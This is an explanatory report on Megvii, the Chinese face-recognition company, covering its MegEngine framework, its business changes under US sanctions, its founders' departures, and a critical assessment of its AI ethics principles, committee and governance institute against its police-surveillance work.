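In March 2020 Megvii released MegEngine, its deep-learning framework, as open-source software. Engineers use a framework to build and train neural networks, which they describe as a series of operations on arrays of numbers. The framework runs the operations, measures the error in the result, and works backwards to calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect that error. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process. It also translates every step into instructions for the chip. The most widely used frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, come from Google and Facebook.

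The MegEngine framework is part of Brain++, a system Megvii uses to train its own models, store and label data, and divide computing power among researchers. Megvii began building Brain++ in 2015, so MegEngine was not a response to the sanctions, though its release suited the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American platforms.

MegEngine reduced Megvii's dependence on American technology only a little. TensorFlow and PyTorch are free to download, so Megvii had not lost access to them. Its own researchers kept using PyTorch. The main release of YOLOX, their popular object detector, runs on it, with a separate version for MegEngine. MegEngine's fastest training also ran on Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own programming software, so Megvii still relied on American hardware, which is where the Entity List applies.

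Megvii has since worked on the chips as well. 环球网's *旷视科技董事长兼CEO赵康：TMF决定物理世界AI场景的纵深* (2026), a report on a conference speech by Megvii's current chief executive, Zhao Kang, describes a partnership with the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. According to Zhao, Megvii's main vision model now runs 30% faster on Hygon's newest accelerator, and adapting Megvii's smaller models costs 70% less. He says all the improvements together let a safety-monitoring agent watch ten construction tasks at once, up from four.

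These figures come from a supplier and compare Hygon chips before and after tuning, so they don't show how Hygon compares with Nvidia. They also concern running finished models, which needs less powerful hardware than training them. Zhao chose Hygon partly because its chips are compatible with software written for Nvidia's CUDA platform, so Megvii's replacement for American hardware still follows Nvidia's conventions.

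### Devices, warehouses and fever cameras

Megvii had begun moving from pure software into hardware before the sanctions. It bought a maker of warehouse robots in 2018. In January 2019 it launched Hetu, which assigns jobs to warehouse robots and plans their routes so that they do not collide. By the time of its Hong Kong filing, it described its business as connected devices for people, cities and supply chains.

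Early in the pandemic, Megvii also sold fever-screening systems and tested them in Beijing's Haidian district. An ordinary camera found each face, even behind a mask, and an infrared camera measured forehead temperature. The system alerted staff if the reading was too high. Skin temperature is only a rough guide to fever, and demand for such systems fell as the emergency passed.

The logistics business lasted longer, but Megvii spun it off as Atomix in July 2024. Atomix had annual revenue of nearly 1 billion yuan, which was large relative to Megvii's total revenue in 2020. It ranked second in the world in sales of four-way shuttles, flat carts that carry pallets along the rails of a storage rack. In June 2026, Dexmal bought Atomix. Megvii's co-founder Tang Wenbin had started Dexmal, a robotics company, the year before with much of his old team.

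### The founders leave

In July 2024 Yin Qi, Megvii's chief executive, agreed to buy shares in Lifan Technology, a vehicle maker in Chongqing, from a company in the Geely car group for 2.43 billion yuan. The deal gave him an indirect stake of 19.91%, while a fund owned by Geely and a Chongqing state company remained the largest shareholder, with 29.85%. Lifan made him its chairman in November. Sun (2024), in *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology*, noted signs that Megvii's Shanghai application might stop, and Megvii withdrew it the same month.

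Lifan became Qianli Technology in February 2025 and now focuses on driver assistance and other AI for cars. In January 2026 Yin also became chairman of StepFun, a Shanghai company that develops large language models. Gasgoo's *Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of StepFun* reports that he sets its overall strategy and technical direction. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firm Stepfun Raises USD719 Mln for Model Development* reports that his appointment and the funding round came on the same day. The round raised about $719 million, close to what Megvii had hoped to raise in either of its listings.

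Yin no longer holds any post at Megvii. In January 2025 he, Tang and the third founder, Yang Mu, pledged all their Megvii shares to a Chongqing government investment fund as security for an obligation. This was not a sale, though Chinese commentators took it as a sign that the founders were leaving.

### Megvii in 2026

Megvii still operates, though some of those commentators have written it off. In October 2026, Zhao Kang, its chairman and chief executive, marked the company's fifteenth anniversary with a letter to staff. He wrote that Megvii would stop trying to cover every use of AI and concentrate on what he called the operation of physical spaces. It now sells AI agents for city management, transport, business intelligence, industrial safety and office management, all built on a platform called POA OS.

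One of these agents, the safety product, converts a factory's written procedures into rules and checks camera footage against them during dangerous work such as welding or working at height. When it detects a breach, it grades the danger, alerts someone, opens a work order, and escalates the matter if nobody deals with it in time. 环球网 adds that it can also use readings from sensors and industrial control systems. This is very different from a police watchlist, but city management is still on the product list, and Zhao's letter does not rule out police customers.

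Megvii expects to make a profit in 2026. The letter supports this with growth rates, such as an expected doubling of business-intelligence contracts, but gives no revenue. The company's last full published accounts cover the first half of 2021. It does not disclose how many people it employs, only that over 60% work in research and development, but the workforce is far smaller than it was in 2020. In late October 2026 a rumour spread that Megvii was considering another Hong Kong listing to raise between $500 million and $1 billion, the same range as in 2019. Megvii responded that it had "no specific IPO plan".

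### How much the sanctions explain

Megvii was losing money before the US restrictions. It lost 14.63 billion yuan between the start of 2018 and the middle of 2021. Much of this was an accounting effect, because when a start-up's valuation rises, the increase in the value of its investors' preferred shares counts as a loss. The underlying business also lost money. City projects needed custom work for each customer, integrators took much of the margin, and customers paid slowly, so more sales meant more staff and more unpaid bills. Sales to the companies of Ant, a Megvii shareholder, also fell from 25.66 million yuan in 2018 to about 22,000 yuan in 2020.

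SenseTime is the best comparison, because it faced the same Entity List rule and sold similar products. The Treasury added SenseTime to the NS-CMIC List on 10 December 2021, the day the company was due to price its Hong Kong offering. SenseTime postponed the offering, excluded American investors, found others to replace them and listed on 30 December.

The listing gave SenseTime money to change direction, which Megvii did not have. In the first half of 2024, SenseTime's revenue rose 21% to 1.74 billion yuan. Generative AI brought in 60% of that, after growing 256% in a year. Revenue from everything else, including its older computer-vision business, therefore fell by about 40%. Some of that fall may come from relabelling old products as generative AI, but the market Megvii depended on still seems to have been shrinking, even for a rival with money. Even with its new business, SenseTime kept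 losing money and cutting staff.

Newer companies have also raised money under sanctions. The US added Zhipu, a language-model developer, to the Entity List in January 2025, and the company listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later. KrASIA's *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?* treats that share listing as part of a wave of investment in Chinese language models.

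The sanctions probably did the most damage in the winter of 2019–20, when they gave investors a new reason to hesitate over Megvii's application to list in Hong Kong. They have also raised its computing costs ever since. But the 38-month delay to its Shanghai listing application did more lasting harm, and Chinese regulators most likely caused that delay.

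## What did Megvii's ethics principles, committee and governance institute do?

Megvii built its ethics programme between July 2019 and January 2020, while it was trying to list in Hong Kong. It published a set of principles, announced a committee to oversee them, told investors that its customers had to respect human rights, and founded an institute to study AI governance. Few Chinese AI companies had gone as far at the time. But there is no public evidence that the programme ever stopped a sale or removed a product feature.

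### The six principles

Megvii (2019) published its Core Principles of AI Practice on 8 July. They fill less than a page, and the company said it had based them on its own management standards.

| Principle | What it calls for | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Obeying the law and generally accepted ethical principles, and not weaponising the technology | Partly. Military sales might come to light, but Megvii did not define weaponising |
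| Human oversight | People able to oversee AI decisions and intervene if necessary | Only by seeing how each customer runs its system |
| Technical robustness and security | Accurate systems that withstand attack, with extensive testing and rigorous monitoring | Partly. Researchers can test Face++ online, but not the systems inside police networks |
| Fairness and diversity | As little systematic bias as possible, and AI available to all regardless of age, gender or race | Partly. Outside audits had already measured bias in Face++, but Megvii set no limit for an acceptable gap |
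| Accountability | Auditable systems, and prompt correction of errors once someone finds them | Hardly. Megvii did not offer to let outside auditors in or to publish its errors |
| Data and privacy protection | Strict protection and secure storage of end users' personal information | Hardly. A leak would reveal a failure, but outsiders cannot inspect the storage |

Only the integrity principle uses the word "we". The others describe what AI systems and their developers should do, so it is hard to show that Megvii has broken them.

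The wording also leaves gaps on surveillance. The fairness principle calls for AI to be available to people of every race, but it does not clearly rule out software that sorts people by race. The privacy principle covers "end users", who in a police camera system are arguably the officers watching the screen rather than the people being filmed. An alarm that flags Uyghur faces could satisfy the oversight principle if an officer checked each alert before acting. An employee who objected to such a product would have had to rely mainly on the general promise to follow accepted ethical principles.

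Dai, in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*, reported that the Hong Kong prospectus contained eight principles, and finews.asia's *Chinese AI Firm Assures Ethics With Standalone Section in IPO Prospectus* gave the same number. Both articles name only five, all of which are among the six Megvii published. The Chinese version of Megvii's text also has six headings, according to Shang (2019), in *Megvii Publishes "AI Application Criteria", Becoming Industry Rule Maker*, and the company has kept to six since. Most likely, someone reached eight by counting "technical robustness and security" and "fairness and diversity" as two principles each. The number may also come from confusion with the Chinese government's own eight AI principles, published three weeks before Megvii's.

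### The ethics committee

Megvii's August 2019 prospectus describes a six-member AI Ethics Committee chaired by Yin Qi, then the company's chief executive. The committee was to look into ethical problems at the company and report its decisions and recommendations to the board. Employees could raise concerns with it in confidence. Quartz noted that the committee would include members from outside the company.

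This arrangement gave Yin a lot of control. An employee worried about a police contract would have complained to a committee led by the man responsible for winning those contracts. If the committee had recommended dropping a contract, the recommendation would have gone to the board of a company that Yin and his two co-founders controlled.

The prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French electrical equipment company Schneider Electric, as an outside member of the committee. He told IPVM in 2020 that he had never been part of it and had no relationship with Megvii. He said the company had approached him in mid-2019 and he had declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled".

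Lagarrigue may still have been considering the offer when Megvii filed the prospectus, in which case the company named him too early. That would still be a serious mistake in a document investors use to decide whether to buy shares. Yin later called the committee the first of its kind at a Chinese AI company and dated it to July 2019, but Lagarrigue's account casts doubt on that date. If he is right, the committee did not yet exist in any practical sense when the prospectus described it to investors.

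None of the committee's decisions is public, so what it did afterwards is unknown. Its chairman has since left Megvii. SenseTime was more open, and its ethics committee published a white paper on AI governance in September 2022 as an annual report, with chapters on the company's governance practice and on ethical product design. Outsiders can compare that report with what SenseTime sells, though a company's report about itself proves little.

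### The customers' promise

Megvii also told investors that its customers had to promise not to use its technology for "any illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringement of human rights". The terms of use for Face++ contain the same promise.

The promise is easiest to enforce on Face++, where Megvii can see which account sent a request and cut that account off. But the known check of the Face++ account in the Xinjiang police app came only after Human Rights Watch found the code.

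City systems are much harder to supervise, because Megvii does not host the data and usually sells through integrators. In those sales, the promise comes from the integrator that installs the cameras, not from the police who use them. It is unclear whether the integrator must get a similar promise from the police.

The word "inappropriate" gives Megvii room to object to a use that is legal in China, but there is no known case in which it did so. Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) reported a warning in the prospectus that the company's measures against misuse might not always work. The warning was accurate, but it is not much of an admission because lawyers put similar ones in most prospectuses.

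### The governance institute

On 8 January 2020, three months after the US restricted exports to it, Megvii announced an AI Governance Research Institute. The institute aimed to work with academics and the wider public to study problems that AI raises around the world, according to Finet (2020), a Hong Kong financial news site. Megvii named no director or staff in the announcement. Finet quoted Zeng Yi, who ran an AI ethics centre at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that Megvii had helped to found.

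The institute started with a list of ten global AI governance events. Three were Chinese:

- A primary school in Zhejiang province put headbands on its pupils that supposedly measured their concentration.
- A face-swapping app claimed permanent, transferable rights over its users' faces.
- A professor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou after it made face recognition the only way for annual ticket holders to get in.

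The other seven came from elsewhere:

- The European Patent Office refused patents that named an AI as the inventor.
- A smart speaker told a woman in England to stab herself in the heart.
- California banned face recognition in police body cameras.
- A driver died in a crash while using his car's self-driving system.
- A research laboratory demonstrated software that could write convincing fake news.
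- A Stanford study found that software could guess people's sexual orientation from photographs better than humans could.
- The BBC published a ranking of the jobs that machines were most likely to replace.

Megvii described the events as the most controversial and representative of recent years and did not otherwise explain how it chose them. None involves Xinjiang or the Chinese police. The Chinese cases concern a school, an app and a zoo.

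California's ban is the only case about police use of face recognition. Megvii reported both sides of that debate, including the view of a police chiefs' leader that officers should embrace the technology. It also mentioned criticism of Amazon and other companies whose software had trouble identifying the sex of darker-skinned people. It did not mention that its own Face++ software had shown the same problem in the *Gender Shades* audit two years earlier.

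The Stanford study most resembled Megvii's own controversy. Megvii quoted a psychologist who warned that judging people by their appearance would be disastrous, and it mentioned the danger to people in countries where homosexuality is illegal. Software that infers ethnicity from a face poses a similar danger to a persecuted minority, and Megvii had applied for a patent on a system with that function seven months earlier.

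A few searches found no later list or report from the institute, though some may exist. Even Megvii's own website has little about the institute. The timeline in Megvii's *Leader and Practitioner in AI* includes the Core Principles and a virtual make-up product from April 2020, but not the institute or the committee. An August 2025 copy of Megvii's *Responsible AI* page is a short, general statement that repeats phrases from the institute's launch. In it, Megvii promises an approach to governance that is "involved, non-confrontational, and action-driven" but gives no example of an action.

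### Yin Qi and the law

According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), Yin Qi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2020 that Megvii had been the first company in the world to use face recognition in finance, five years earlier. There were no laws or industry standards to follow at the time, he said, so Megvii had to govern the technology while developing it. He thought the most important open question was now who holds the rights over data from images of people's faces, since the answer affects contracts and product design. He also wanted national standards for how companies exchange and price data. He compared unresolved legal and ethical conflicts to time bombs that could destroy a company.

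This was an ordinary commercial argument for regulation. Megvii was also well placed to help write the rules. By July 2019 it had taken part in drafting 19 AI-related standards, according to Shang, who observed that industry rules tend to favour established companies. Xu Yuncheng, Megvii's chief operating officer, said that cooperation on AI governance could also improve relations between China and the United States, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Security and Strategy Experts Expresses Concern about AI Governance*. Neither man's reported remarks mentioned the police.

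China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats face data as sensitive personal information, whereas Yin had treated it largely as something companies must clearly own before they can trade it. Under the law, a company needs a specific purpose and a strong need for the data, and usually the person's separate consent, which the person can withdraw. The law gave Yin more of what he wanted on standards, because it instructed the national internet regulator to draw up special rules for face recognition.

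Those rules took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, as the Hangzhou wildlife park was accused of doing. It must normally keep face data on the device that collected it, and must register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. The rules exempt research and the training of algorithms, so much of Megvii's development work falls outside them.

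For police use, both the law and the 2025 rules allow face-recognition cameras in public places where public security requires them, as long as there are clear signs. The law applies to state bodies, but they need not inform people if doing so would interfere with their duties. In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report on Chinese AI ethics, the Berlin research institute MERICS expected a draft of the law to have little effect on state surveillance, because the authorities can always invoke national security or the public interest.

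The 2025 rules did not close this gap. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, was one of the two bodies that issued them. A draft from August 2023 would have banned using face recognition to analyse someone's race, ethnicity or religion, with exceptions that included national security and public safety. Those exceptions would probably have covered most police work, and the final rules left out the ban. Chinese law now puts real limits on how banks, shops and landlords use face recognition, but very few on how the police use it.

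The Chinese government has also adopted the idea of ethics committees inside companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) described this as the science ministry's approach to AI governance, alongside the internet regulator's rules for algorithms and a state think tank's system for testing products. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes newer rules that combine ethics reviews and expert reassessment with service centres to help companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft that lists fairness, transparency and accountability among the principles for these reviews. Megvii set up its committee early, and companies like it now have less choice about whether to review their work.

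### Was it ethics-washing?

Ethics-washing means using ethical commitments to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Critics who accuse Megvii of ethics-washing can point first to when it published its principles. FinanceAsia's *Megvii's IPO raises question* reported that the Human Rights Watch report of May 2019 made investors nervous, and that Megvii's executives held a conference call to reassure them. Some shareholders had to answer public questions about their stakes. Caixin Global reported that Megvii had been rethinking its listing, partly because foreign investors had doubts about how China used face recognition. Megvii released the Core Principles two months after the Human Rights Watch report. Its prospectus, which had a separate section on ethics, followed seven weeks later.

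Megvii complained in its prospectus that the report had done "significant damages to our reputation", and Elegant presented the committee and the customers' promise as a response to that damage. The complaint was fair, since Human Rights Watch had corrected the accusation by then, but Megvii may also have been trying to reassure investors.

Megvii would probably have published principles in 2019 even without a scandal, though, because other Chinese organizations were doing the same. In May 2019 a group led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, notes that a draft pledge on self-discipline for the AI industry, backed by China's industry ministry, came out the same month. The science ministry's eight principles followed in June. Tencent had published its own principles in 2018, and Baidu also issued some.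 A Megvii executive sat on the seven-member government committee responsible for AI governance, so the company knew that government principles were coming. The prospectus section and the invitation to a French executive look more like attempts to win over foreign investors.

Whether the commitments changed anything matters more than why Megvii made them. Yin told investors that they were "real policies, not mere words", but admitted that it was early days. The best evidence for his claim came later, in January 2021, when Megvii promised to withdraw its Uyghur patent application and renounced ethnic labelling altogether. This is the most specific ethical commitment the company is known to have made, and it goes well beyond the Core Principles.

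But Megvii made that promise only after outsiders had exposed the application. In the 18 months after the principles came out, neither the committee nor the whistle-blowing procedure led Megvii to announce a withdrawal. Either the committee did not know about the application or it did not object strongly enough. Megvii's reported lack of revenue from Xinjiang in the first half of 2019 does not count as a success for the programme either, because the principles came out later.

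In 2021, MERICS credited Megvii as one of the few Chinese companies to create internal structures for carrying out its principles, but found it unclear what changes, if any, the committee had made. It raised the possibility that corporate ethics declarations in China were "empty commitments" that only served companies' reputations. It also pointed out that Chinese AI companies have strong reasons to supply what the police want and little power to refuse, because the government supports them, regulates them and buys from them. Even a sincere committee at Megvii would have faced this problem, because the company depended on city systems for most of its revenue and turning down police work would have threatened the whole business.

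The evidence supports the charge that the programme had little effect, at least until outsiders intervened, but it gives weaker support to the charge of bad faith. MERICS observed that many Chinese AI companies do not seem to regard police work as an ethical problem, which would fit Megvii's choice of cases for its list and Yin's remarks in Shanghai. The company may have cared about consumer privacy, data rights and accidents without ever intending its principles to apply to the police.
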